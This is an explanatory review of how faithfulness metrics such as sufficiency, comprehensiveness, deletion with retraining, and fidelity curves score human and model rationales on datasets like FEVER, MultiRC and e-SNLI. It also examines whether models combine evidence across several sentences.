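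Redundancy also limits how high a score can go. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two small artificial models that read four features, each with the value 1. One model needs either feature of a pair, and the other needs both:

"or" model: 0.7 (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ or x₄)

"and" model: 0.7 (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 (x₃ and x₄)

Both models output 1 for the full input. The researchers remove one feature after another and average the total drops in output after each removal. In the "or" model, removing x₁ changes nothing, and then removing x₂ lowers the output by 0.7. The best possible order gives total drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.6. No explanation of this model can score higher, however accurate it is. In the "and" model, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.7, and then removing x₃ lowers it by the remaining 0.3. The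 total drops are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, and the average is 0.925.

Alternative pieces of evidence, such as the two sentences about Joan Crawford's marriages in FEVER, behave like the "or" model. The two sentences about lightning in MultiRC, which work only together, behave like the "and" model. If evidence from MultiRC scored higher than evidence from FEVER, part of the difference could come from how the evidence fits together, even if the model used it perfectly in both datasets. The effect on sufficiency, where lower values are better, is the opposite. The best possible average drop is 0.325 for the "or" model and 0.65 for the "and" model.

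Edin and colleagues find similar differences between real language models. On the same dataset, the highest possible comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for one and poor for the other. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models anyway. Their correction rescales each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can reach for that model and text:

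normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the exact limits requires trying every deletion order, and a ten-word text has more than 3.6 million. For longer texts, a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step estimates the limits. The correction makes models easier to compare, but we still can't tell from it whether a particular low score comes from redundancy.

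Madsen, Meade and colleagues address that question by recalculating the importance scores after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked, a good explanation method should rank "liked" highly, so the next round masks it too. In a dataset of repetitive medical records about diabetes, gradient-based scores passed the faithfulness test only when they were recalculated this way. The procedure has no direct equivalent for human rationales, because the annotators' marks stay the same after each deletion. The closest substitute is a rationale that covers all the evidence from the start. Some datasets are designed to provide this, but others, such as the original movie reviews, are not.

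### Cut-up text

The main objection to deletion tests is that the edited text is unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because evidence is missing, and an unchanged output may be just as arbitrary.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the second problem with a procedure called input reduction. They repeatedly removed the word whose absence would reduce the model's confidence least, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. For a model that answered questions about a paragraph, they shortened only the question. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on ?" shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. As a rationale for the question, "did" would have a sufficiency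 drop of −0.13, which is better than the 0 that a rationale would get for fully preserving the model's confidence.

Such results were typical. On average, questions shrank to 2.3 words, and the second sentences of pairs in SNLI (the source dataset for e-SNLI) shrank to 1.5. Unlike the models, people struggled with the shortened questions, and their F1 on the question-answering examples fell from 81 to 32. Asked to choose between a shortened question and a random selection of words from the original, they picked the shortened one only 54 percent of the time.

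One interpretation is that the model hardly needs the question because the paragraph contains an obvious candidate for an answer, which would be a real failure to use the input. Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, because training rewards confident predictions on normal text and doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. One of their examples supports both views. The paragraph gives the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. The test deleted "Broncos" first, and the model remained confident in its answer. The question was still almost intact, so unfamiliar text is a weak explanation, and the model seems not to have been using the team's name. Once only a few scattered words remain, it's hard to say what the model's confidence reflects.

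Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the opposite effect, in which deletion does too much damage. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in images with an average colour, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original classifier's accuracy fell mainly because it had never seen such images.

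Random deletions offer a partial check on this problem in text. ERASER's random scores on MultiRC have a comprehensiveness of only 0.029, even though the largest of those deletions remove half the tokens. Gaps alone did not disturb that classifier much on average, so they are unlikely to explain all of LIME's 0.213. But LIME's deletions are not random, and a method that looks for the deletions with the largest effect may find ones that happen to confuse the model.

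### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed solving the problem with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A researcher scores the importance of the features in every training and test example, removes the top-scoring ones, trains a new model from scratch on the modified data, and measures its accuracy. The researcher repeats this with increasing shares of the features removed and compares the results with random removal. Because the new model is trained on examples with similar gaps, gaps in the test examples should no longer disrupt its predictions.

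A test on artificial data shows the benefit of retraining. Only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked these four last. When they removed features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly even while they were removing only useless features, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

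But the retrained model is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, and it can learn to use features that the original ignored. If researchers removed all the marked evidence from FEVER and a new model still predicted the labels well, they would know that the claims or the unmarked sentences contain enough information to do so, but the original model may not have used that information. Retraining therefore reveals more about what information a dataset contains than about what a particular model uses. It can still help researchers find shortcuts, and Zaidan and colleagues did something similar in 2007 when they trained classifiers on film reviews without the marked phrases.

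The positions of deleted words can also reveal the label. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that retraining leaks the correct label, as well as requiring a lot of computation and testing a substitute model. Human rationales in e-SNLI could cause an obvious leak, because the rules about which sentence to mark differed by label. If a researcher masked every marked word, a new model could learn much about the label from the masks' positions alone. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the retraining procedure persistently favours blurry importance maps.

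### Models that expect missing text

Hase and colleagues disagree with part of Hooker's reasoning. They argue that for a single trained model, the output clearly changed because part of the input was replaced. They worry instead about what the change represents. People expect an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data, but if the data never included text with gaps, the output for such text depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers the model started from. They imagine a model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. A deletion test replaces each word with a mask, so every score depends on the model's output for the mask, which the model has learned nothing about.

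The way researchers remove words affects how accurate a model remains. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, from ten random starting points each, and removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random in five ways. The models were most accurate when the researchers replaced tokens with the mask symbol used in pretraining or blocked the model's attention to them. On film reviews, RoBERTa was up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate when they cut tokens out altogether, as Carton and colleagues did, and BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate when they replaced the numbers that represent a token with zeros.

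Training models on texts with gaps helped far more than changing what replaced the deleted tokens. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed at random, and kept the label. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 33.9 to 22.1 points on FEVER and from 39.8 to 28.6 on MultiRC, but only from 82.2 to 75.3 on SNLI. If we attribute the whole decline to the ordinary models' confusion over gaps, that confusion accounted for between 8 and 35 percent of LIME's comprehensiveness across the five datasets in their main results, which makes the objection serious but leaves most of the measured effect in place.

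Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended this approach to any amount of missing text. During fine-tuning, they left half of each batch intact and masked the other half at random rates from 0 to 100 percent. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on 16 datasets, although it needed up to about twice as much training. To check whether masked test inputs were familiar to the model, they compared its internal activity on those inputs with its activity on randomly masked validation texts. This check can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar. The masked texts passed consistently only after fine-tuning with masks, except on a few datasets when all the text was masked. Without that fine-tuning, models given fully masked texts did worse than always guessing the most common label.

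These methods still require choosing what a model should do when evidence is missing. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on shortened inputs, but rewarded uncertain predictions. Accuracy on normal text held steady, and the average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Hase and colleagues, and later Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, rewarded models for predicting the original label from whatever remained. The output can then be read as an estimate of how strongly the remaining words indicate the label. But this training may also teach a model to use leftover clues, including shortcuts, that it would otherwise have ignored. Neither approach can test an existing model as it is, because the training changes the model.

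In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train their language model, Steerling-8B, with gaps from the start. It learned from 1.2 trillion tokens of text by filling in masked tokens, so a mask has always meant that information is missing. They set two conditions for faithful importance scores. "Agreement" requires the scores to predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone changes the input. "Validity" requires the model's training to have covered changes of that kind, a condition that ordinary deletion tests fail.

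Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Redundancy remains a problem because the researchers define a token's importance as the effect of removing it alone, so "great" and "liked" could each receive a low score in the review that contains both. The agreement condition would reveal this only if someone also tested removing both words together.

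### Softer ways to remove words

Two other proposals from 2026 change the deletion method instead of the training. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) build on soft deletion, an existing method that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and so needs no cut-off. They show that the method favours explanations with high scores overall. Suppose one explanation scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words in the same order, but in a sufficiency test the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps one.

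Huang and Chan remove this advantage by raising each explanation's scores to a power chosen so that every explanation keeps the same expected share of the words. To keep half the words on average, the power would be about 2.6 for the first explanation and 0.5 for the second. They tested the method on the language models Llama and Mistral. The method makes the comparison between explanations fairer, but soft deletion still replaces the missing words with zeros, one of the more disruptive replacements that Hase and colleagues tried on ordinary models.

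Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid gaps altogether. They consider every token that could stand in a given position of a prompt, and weight each one by how likely the language model finds it there. The importance of the original token is the logarithm of a ratio:

importance = log [p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

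The denominator is a weighted average over all possible replacements. The model therefore never receives masked or shortened text, although some replacements will read oddly. Hase and colleagues had tried a similar average, using BERT to suggest the replacements, and found it regularly more than 10 points worse than the best alternative.

Plausible replacements can also put back what the researcher meant to remove. In "The movie is great . I really liked it .", the most likely substitutes for "great" are other words of praise, so the average would change little even if the model relied heavily on that word. The calculation also covers only one token at a time. A marked sentence in FEVER has about 31 tokens, and the number of possible replacements multiplies with each one.

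## How do human rationales score, and does it matter if the evidence spans several sentences?

Researchers developed sufficiency and comprehensiveness to judge rationales selected by a model or an explanation method. In 2020, Carton and colleagues made what they believed was the first systematic attempt to score human rationales the same way. Many researchers treat human rationales as the standard for model rationales. If human rationales score badly, a model rationale can match them and still fail these faithfulness tests.

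### Six datasets and four kinds of model

The task in the movie review, SST and WikiAttack datasets is to label a single text. In MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI, it is to decide how one text relates to a question, a claim or a second sentence. Carton and colleagues trained four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and RoBERTa. Logistic regression adds up weights for features of the text, such as single words, and a random forest averages the votes of many decision trees. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a text in order, updating a running summary.

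RoBERTa was the most accurate model on every dataset, but in five of the six, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Taken at face value, this means the most accurate model was the least able to use the evidence people marked.

Low confidence is part of the explanation. On SST, the logistic regression model often gave its predicted label a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7. If a model's probability is 0.6 with the full text and 0.5 with no text, it can drop by only 0.1, so almost any rationale looks sufficient. A model that starts at 0.99 can drop almost five times as far. Models that learn little have a similar advantage, because when a prediction hardly depends on the words, nearly any selection of words will reproduce it. Logistic regression, for example, never reached meaningful accuracy on MultiRC. Normalising by the null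 difference removed the weaker models' general advantage, but logistic regression on SST still scored very highly on both measures because its null difference was very small.

Comprehensiveness showed the opposite trend. RoBERTa scored between 0.3 and 0.5, while logistic regression and the random forest scored far lower. A score of 0.4 means, for example, that deleting the marked text lowers the probability of the predicted label from 0.95 to 0.55. With two labels, 0.55 is close to chance, so on average the deletion made RoBERTa much less confident in its predictions.

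For FEVER, however, some of that damage comes from deleting the claim itself. Carton and colleagues count the claim as part of the rationale, so the comprehensiveness test removes it along with the marked sentence. A model that classified claims from their wording alone would also become less confident.

The scores also changed during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the data, but its sufficiency on FEVER kept changing, and its comprehensiveness on MultiRC did not peak when its accuracy did. Two equally accurate versions of one model can therefore appear to rely on the evidence to different degrees. Kamp and colleagues also found large differences between models. On e-SNLI, BERT's sufficiency differed greatly from that of three other small models, including ModernBERT, whose confidence was on the whole higher with the rationale alone than with the full text.

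### Differences between labels

With RoBERTa, sufficiency was similar across the labels of most datasets, with e-SNLI as the main exception, but comprehensiveness varied much more. In FEVER, removing the rationale had a larger effect on "refuted" predictions than on "supported" ones. Carton and colleagues considered whether evidence that refutes a claim might be harder to replace, or whether the model might predict "supported" by default, in which case removing the evidence would affect that prediction less.

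Normalisation helps to show whether a gap between labels comes from the model's default or from the evidence. Suppose a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.70 for an empty input and "refuted" a probability of 0.30. If both labels start at 0.95 on their respective claims, the probability can fall by 0.25 for a supported claim and by 0.65 for a refuted one. If deletion lowers the first by 0.20 and the second by 0.52, the raw scores are very different, but each drop is 80 percent of the possible drop. In FEVER, the gap between the labels closed after normalisation, which suggests that it came from the model's default rather than the evidence.

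The gap remained for the movie reviews and MultiRC, where rationales were still more comprehensive for negative reviews than for positive ones, and for false answers than for true ones. Carton and colleagues suspect an interaction between the task and what the model learned, but do not identify it.

Normalisation also puts the two measures on the same scale, and it revealed that human rationales were less comprehensive in the three single-text tasks than in the three that compare texts. Later work has applied the normalised scores to model rationales. For example, *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used them to make comparisons across models fairer.

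### Accuracy from the rationale alone

A drop in probability need not change any predictions, so Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy under three regimes:

- They trained and tested the model on full texts.
- They trained it on full texts and tested it on rationales alone.
- They trained and tested it on rationales alone.

The second regime is the usual sufficiency test, and the third lets the model get used to shortened text. The researchers expected the first to give the best results, because the model has all the information and no unfamiliar gaps. In four of the six datasets, one of the other two regimes did better.

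Accuracy and sufficiency often disagreed. RoBERTa's sufficiency was about 0.85 on both MultiRC and SST, but when it read only the rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST. The two can disagree because sufficiency measures how well the rationale preserves the model's confidence in its original prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. Suppose the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.80 after reading the whole paragraph and 0.30 after reading only the rationale. Its sufficiency is 1 − (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.50, a poor score, although its answer is now correct.

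Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, give an example from MultiRC in which the question is how many people Susan called. The paragraph says that Susan, who is planning a birthday party, called all of her friends and that she has five. It then goes through the friends one by one, explaining who might not come. A model that selected its own rationale missed the word "five" and rejected the correct answer, "5". The same model accepted the answer when it read only the human rationale.

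BERT's accuracy on MultiRC rose from 68.1 percent with full paragraphs to 73.9 percent with human rationales. Of the 26 percent of items that BERT got wrong from the rationale, it got 27 percent right from the full text. Switching from full text to rationales therefore changed about 7 percent of all answers from right to wrong and about 13 percent from wrong to right.

If deleting the unmarked text corrects BERT's answer, then that text had influenced the original answer. This happened for roughly one item in eight, where the full paragraph contained the necessary evidence but other text in it led BERT to the wrong answer.

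More capable language models behave differently. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a few solved examples and then 300 items from each of five datasets. The table combines some of their results with those of Carton, Kanoria and Tan. All figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Dataset | Model | Full text | Rationale only | Rationale removed |
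|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | BERT | 68.1 | 73.9 | Not reported |
| MultiRC | GPT-4 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 66.3 |
| MultiRC | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.7 | 66.6 |
| FEVER | BERT | 90.2 | 89.4 | Not reported |
| e-SNLI | BERT | 89.7 | 73.9 | Not reported |
| WikiAttack | GPT-4 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| WikiAttack | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.3 | 90.1 | 56.3 |

On MultiRC, both language models did worse with the rationale alone. GPT-4 reached 88.7 percent accuracy when given the whole paragraph together with the marked evidence, so pointing out the evidence did not help it either. The simplest explanation is that the rest of the paragraph rarely distracted GPT-4 and was sometimes necessary, for instance to work out what a pronoun refers to. BERT therefore benefited from the rationales partly because it is weak at reading comprehension.

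Some gains on rationales arise because the rationale gives away the label. In WikiAttack, a harmless comment usually has an empty rationale, so a model can predict that there was no attack when it receives no text. In e-SNLI, the annotation rules let the label leak through the choice of rationale words. When Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained BERT on full texts and rationales together, its accuracy on e-SNLI rationales came close to 100 percent, which they attributed to this leakage. The same training also greatly improved rationale-only accuracy on MultiRC. That gain is more credible because true and false answers to a question share the same rationale, which makes leakage less likely.

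### How fidelity curves work

Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness shows how the parts of a rationale fit together. A rationale that contains the entire text is perfectly sufficient and as comprehensive as possible, but it doesn't single out any evidence. Carton and colleagues therefore introduced fidelity curves, which show how each score changes as tokens are randomly removed from a rationale. They removed 5 percent of the tokens, then 10 percent, and so on up to 100 percent, repeating each step several times with different random choices and averaging the normalised scores.

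Removing a token from the rationale takes it out of the sufficiency test's input and returns it to the comprehensiveness test's input, which is the text outside the rationale.

Suppose that a model needs both of the marked sentences about lightning from MultiRC, and that we remove the second from the rationale. Sufficiency gets much worse, because the first sentence alone does not give the answer. The comprehensiveness test deletes the rationale from the paragraph, which now leaves the second sentence in place. Comprehensiveness stays high, because the model can't answer from the second sentence without the first.

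Either of FEVER's two sentences about Joan Crawford's marriages is enough to support the claim. If we remove one from the rationale, the other still supports the claim, so sufficiency stays high. But the removed sentence is now in the rest of the document and supports the claim there, so comprehensiveness drops sharply.

The worrying case is a third model, which is given the proposed answer "The discharge of electrons", finds "electrons" in the first lightning sentence, and accepts the answer without using the second. Both scores get much worse if the first sentence is removed but don't change if the second is.

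We can write these cases as formulas if we assume that each sentence is dropped from the rationale with probability r, that the rest of the text is irrelevant, and that a score is 1 when the model's input contains the necessary evidence and 0 otherwise. The last two columns give the average scores for r = 0.2.

| What the model needs | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency at 0.2 | Comprehensiveness at 0.2 |
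|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | (1 − r)² | 1 − r² | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Either sentence | 1 − r² | (1 − r)² | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Only the first | 1 − r | 1 − r | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A model that uses only one of two required sentences should therefore produce two straight lines. If researchers removed whole sentences, they could in principle use the curves to distinguish this model from one that combines the two sentences.

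### The difference between MultiRC and FEVER

Carton and colleagues describe four possible patterns. A slow drop in sufficiency with a fast drop in comprehensiveness indicates redundancy, and the reverse indicates dependence between tokens. Slow drops in both indicate irrelevant tokens, and fast drops in both indicate brevity, meaning that the rationale contains little unnecessary text. They judge "fast" and "slow" by comparing the curves and set no numerical threshold. Their results for RoBERTa were as follows:

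| Dataset | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Slow drop | Fairly fast drop | Redundancy |
| SST | Slow drop | Fairly fast drop | Redundancy |
| WikiAttack | Slow drop | Fairly fast drop | Redundancy |
| e-SNLI | Fairly fast drop | Mostly slow drop | Dependence |
| MultiRC | Fairly fast drop | Mostly slow drop | Dependence |
| FEVER | Fairly fast drop | Fast drop | Irrelevance |

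The results for the single-text tasks make sense because a film review repeats its verdict in many ways. Losing some of the marked phrases therefore has little effect on the prediction, and returning a few of them to the rest of the review restores it. This repetition also fits the lower comprehensiveness of rationales in these tasks.

The contrast between MultiRC and FEVER is more interesting because the two datasets have similar text lengths, mark a similar share of the text and use whole sentences as rationales. Carton and colleagues suggest that the scores may differ because MultiRC's rationales consist of several sentences that depend on one another, while a FEVER rationale is a single continuous snippet. If they are right, the curves are sensitive to multi-sentence evidence, and RoBERTa combines the sentences as the task was designed to require.

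But their reading of FEVER is inconsistent. By their own scheme, fast drops in both curves indicate brevity, but they attribute FEVER's fast drops to irrelevance, which should produce slow ones. In the next paragraph, they group FEVER with MultiRC and e-SNLI as datasets with high dependence. These three descriptions can't all be right, and two of them are opposites.

The scheme is also doubtful on this point. Suppose one word decides the label. Removing a random fifth of the rationale removes that word a fifth of the time, whether the rationale has 5 words or 50, so padding the rationale with irrelevant words doesn't slow the average drop. Padding would slow it if researchers removed a fixed number of words instead of a fixed share.

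### Do several sentences explain the difference?

The main problem with the explanation is that Carton and colleagues removed tokens, not sentences. Within a single sentence, words depend on one another too. "Crawford married four times" no longer supports the claim if "four" is missing, or "married". If a model needs k particular words, the formulas become approximately:

sufficiency = (1 − r)^k

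comprehensiveness = 1 − r^k

With five necessary words and a fifth of the tokens removed, sufficiency falls to 0.33 while comprehensiveness stays above 0.99. This is the pattern for dependence, and it is much stronger than with two necessary sentences. It is the same whether the five words come from one sentence or two, so a model that reads only the first lightning sentence, and needs several of its words, would produce the same curves as a model that combines both sentences. The straight lines that would reveal the single-sentence model appear only if whole sentences are removed.

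Glockner and colleagues built such a model, which predicts from single sentences and performs comparably to BERT on two reasoning tasks.

The e-SNLI results support the same conclusion. The e-SNLI curves have the same shape as MultiRC's, although each premise is usually a single sentence. A contradiction in e-SNLI does involve marked words in both the premise and the hypothesis, so the dependence crosses a sentence boundary. But a FEVER claim depends on its evidence in the same way, and FEVER's comprehensiveness fell fast.

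If words within a sentence depend on one another, it is puzzling that FEVER does not show it. When comprehensiveness drops fast, putting a few words back is enough to restore the prediction. We would not expect this from a model that has to read a whole sentence and compare it with a claim.

The claim itself may explain the fast drop. FEVER's rationales include the claim, so the first words to return may come from it, and words such as "did not" predict the label without any evidence. The drop could then reflect a shortcut rather than the number of sentences the evidence spans. Carton, Kanoria and Tan state that MultiRC's rationales always include the question, so random removal can also garble the question. Repeating the experiment with every claim and question left intact would test this explanation.

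FEVER's curves could also average over different kinds of claim. If half the claims required five particular words and any one of five words were enough for the other half, removing a fifth of the tokens would bring the average to about 0.66 for both scores, below the 0.80 of a straight line. Both curves would drop fast on average, even though they don't both drop fast in either half of the data.

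It is also only roughly correct to describe FEVER's evidence as a single snippet. The training data in DeYoung and colleagues' version has about 1.5 pieces of marked evidence per claim, compared with about 2.3 per item in MultiRC. Since nearly all the claims need only one sentence, most of the extra pieces must be alternatives. Alternatives would speed up the fall in comprehensiveness, as in the Joan Crawford example, but they would also slow the fall in sufficiency, so alternatives alone can't explain FEVER's curves.

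There are only six datasets, and the most important comparison uses only two of them. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that with so few they can't tell whether the differences come from the type of task, the annotation instructions or something peculiar to a dataset. Their explanation is still plausible, but the curves don't support it strongly.

### A partial follow-up

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the paired curves. Carton, Kanoria and Tan came closest, dropping random tokens from human rationales and measuring BERT's accuracy on what remained. This resembles a sufficiency curve, but they did not measure comprehensiveness, the measure on which MultiRC and FEVER had differed.

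On MultiRC, BERT was more accurate with the rationale than with the full text until about 40 percent of the rationale had been removed. On FEVER and e-SNLI, its accuracy was below the full-text level almost from the start. This does not show that MultiRC's rationales are more robust, because BERT began almost six points above its full-text accuracy on MultiRC and slightly below it on FEVER.

They also looked only at the rationales from which BERT gave the right answer, so accuracy started at 100 percent. It fell below the full-text level after about 50 percent of the tokens were removed on MultiRC, 10 percent on FEVER and 3 or 4 percent on e-SNLI. The full-text levels again differ, and BERT's works out at about 82 percent for these MultiRC items, so accuracy had much further to fall before reaching that level than it did on FEVER.

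Still, BERT gave the right answer on MultiRC about 82 percent of the time with half of the tokens missing at random. Losing that many tokens should badly damage two sentences that work only together. Some of the right answers would be lucky guesses between two labels, but the result is hard to reconcile with a model that carefully combines both sentences. It suggests that BERT often needed only a few of the marked words.

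On MultiRC, adding unmarked words to the rationales did much less harm than dropping marked ones. This was still true after Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained BERT on rationales as well as full texts, so unfamiliar input doesn't fully explain the losses. On e-SNLI, however, this training reversed the result, making added words more harmful than missing ones. If the trained model was inferring the label from which words were marked, extra words would have disrupted that signal. The effect of adding or dropping words can therefore depend on how the model was trained, even when the data and rationales stay the same.

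### Removing whole sentences

A more direct test is to remove one sentence of evidence and see whether the model's prediction changes. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, did this for FEVER and for HoVer, a dataset of claims that each need two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on claims with their marked evidence, then removed a sentence from items that all three models had labelled correctly. The remaining evidence still read as normal text, unlike the fragments left by removing random tokens.

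A FEVER claim describes *The Endless River* as an album by a band formed in 1967. One evidence sentence attributes the album to Pink Floyd, and another dates the band's founding to 1965. If either sentence is removed, a careful reader can no longer refute the claim. A model trained on FEVER can then change its label to "not enough information". HoVer has no such label, so there the models could only switch from "supported" to "not supported".

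Atanasova and colleagues selected 200 cases from each dataset in which all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient after a sentence was removed, and asked people whether the remaining evidence was enough. The annotators judged that the removed sentence had been necessary in 119 of the FEVER cases and 156 of the HoVer cases, so all three models had kept the right label without evidence that a person would need. When all three models treated the evidence as insufficient, the annotators agreed in 178 of 200 cases for FEVER and 195 of 200 for HoVer.

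The researchers chose equal numbers of cases in which the models agreed that the evidence was sufficient, agreed that it was not, or disagreed, so these figures are not error rates and don't show how often each situation occurs. The comparison between datasets is also confounded, because the removed sentence was more likely to be necessary in HoVer. Annotators considered it necessary in 543 of 600 sampled cases for HoVer and 434 of 600 for FEVER.

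The models failed less often when only a phrase was missing. Among the cases in which all three accepted evidence without a phrase such as a date or an adjective, annotators judged the missing phrase necessary in 51 of 200 for FEVER and 55 of 200 for HoVer. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that models struggle to connect several sentences, and that they may also rely on patterns in the claims or on facts from pretraining. The test can't separate these explanations, because each would let a model keep its label without the missing sentence. But it detects a failure that the token-based curves would miss, and that failure occurs in the kind of evidence that RoBERTa seemed to use well according to those curves.

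### Two explanations for a low score

A human rationale can score badly because the annotator missed a relevant signal or because the model misused the rationale. Carton and colleagues suggest that such misuse may occur because the model has learned a spurious association.

FEVER provides good evidence for the first explanation, because its annotators often missed relevant sentences. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a report on a competition between fact-checking systems, describes how the organisers had people check evidence that the systems found but that the original annotators had not marked, and used it to extend the test set.

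The evidence for MultiRC is weaker. Elbakian and Carton looked at 87 items for which GPT-4 had failed to quote most of the marked evidence. After they deleted that evidence, GPT-4 still gave the right label for 56 of them (64 percent), and they interpret this as a sign that the paragraph contained other usable evidence. But GPT-4 was also right about 66 percent of the time across all items when their marked evidence was deleted. Since there are only two labels, many of these answers could be guesses.

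The second explanation fits the cases where Atanasova and colleagues found that models kept a label the remaining evidence no longer justified. The annotators in that study read the shortened evidence, so unmarked alternative evidence elsewhere in the document can't explain the models' answers.

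## Can models answer multi-sentence questions from a single sentence?

We can test whether a model combines sentences by limiting it to one and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Glockner and colleagues built a version of BERT that bases each answer on one sentence. On MultiRC, where workers wrote every question to need at least two sentences, this version answered 66.8 percent of items correctly, compared with 67.7 percent for an ordinary BERT that read the whole paragraph. Always answering "false", the more common label, would score 57.2 percent. These results date from 2020 and are low by current standards, which limits what we can conclude from them.

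### How the model chooses a sentence

The model starts from a query, which is either a FEVER claim or a MultiRC question with one proposed answer. It pairs the query with each sentence of the document, and adds one pair that has no sentence, because the query alone sometimes gives away the label. A document with n sentences therefore becomes n + 1 short inputs. BERT reads each input separately and gives every label a score. Training then has four steps:

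1. For each input i, calculate a loss l_i, which is high when the scores favour the wrong label.
2. Take the highest label score as the model's confidence, c_i.
3. Turn the confidences into weights that add up to 1: w_i = exp(c_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j/τ).
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses, Σ w_i l_i.

Suppose the item is the lightning question with the correct answer "The discharge of electrons". With made-up scores for three of the inputs, and τ = 1, the calculation looks like this:

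| Sentence | Score for "true" | Score for "false" | Loss | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eventually the electrons are discharged" | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.84 |
| "This is what we see as lightning" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.31 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum is 0.22, and 0.15 of it comes from the second sentence, which favours the wrong label. Training can reduce that part by changing the label predicted from that sentence or by lowering the model's confidence in it. Over many items, the model learns to be confident about sentences that lead to correct labels, even though training doesn't use the annotators' marked sentences. Without step 3, the losses would be multiplied by raw confidences, and the model could lower the total indefinitely by making those confidences large and negative, without learning anything about the task. The temperature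 τ controls how evenly the weight spreads over the inputs.

The model takes its label from the sentence with the highest confidence and presents that sentence as its rationale. The rationale is faithful at the sentence level because the label depends only on that sentence and the query. It doesn't show which words mattered, or whether the label depended mostly on the query. The model reads every sentence to choose one, so it can search the whole paragraph, but it can't combine information from different sentences.

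### Results on three datasets

Glockner and colleagues also trained a version on both the labels and the annotators' marks. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Dataset | Most common label | BERT, whole text | Single sentence | Single sentence, trained with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 49.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| MultiRC | 57.2 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Movie Reviews | 50.0 | 90.1 | 60.6 | 85.8 |

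The FEVER result is unsurprising because nearly all the claims need only one sentence. About 80 percent of the sentences that the model chose without help were marked as evidence.

Limiting a model to one sentence can hurt its performance, as it did on the movie reviews. Reviewers weigh good points against bad ones, and one negative review praises the actors for several sentences before concluding that the film "ultimately fails". Glockner and colleagues attribute most of the performance gap to this mixture of opinions, and some of it to the small training set and long documents. On MultiRC, as on FEVER, the limit barely reduced performance, even though MultiRC's design should have led to a larger drop.

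The MultiRC average includes a failed run. Three single-sentence models that differed only in their random starting points scored 69.9, 69.0 and 61.3 percent, and the one that scored 61.3 never chose a marked sentence. The other two scored slightly higher than the average for BERT models given the whole paragraph.

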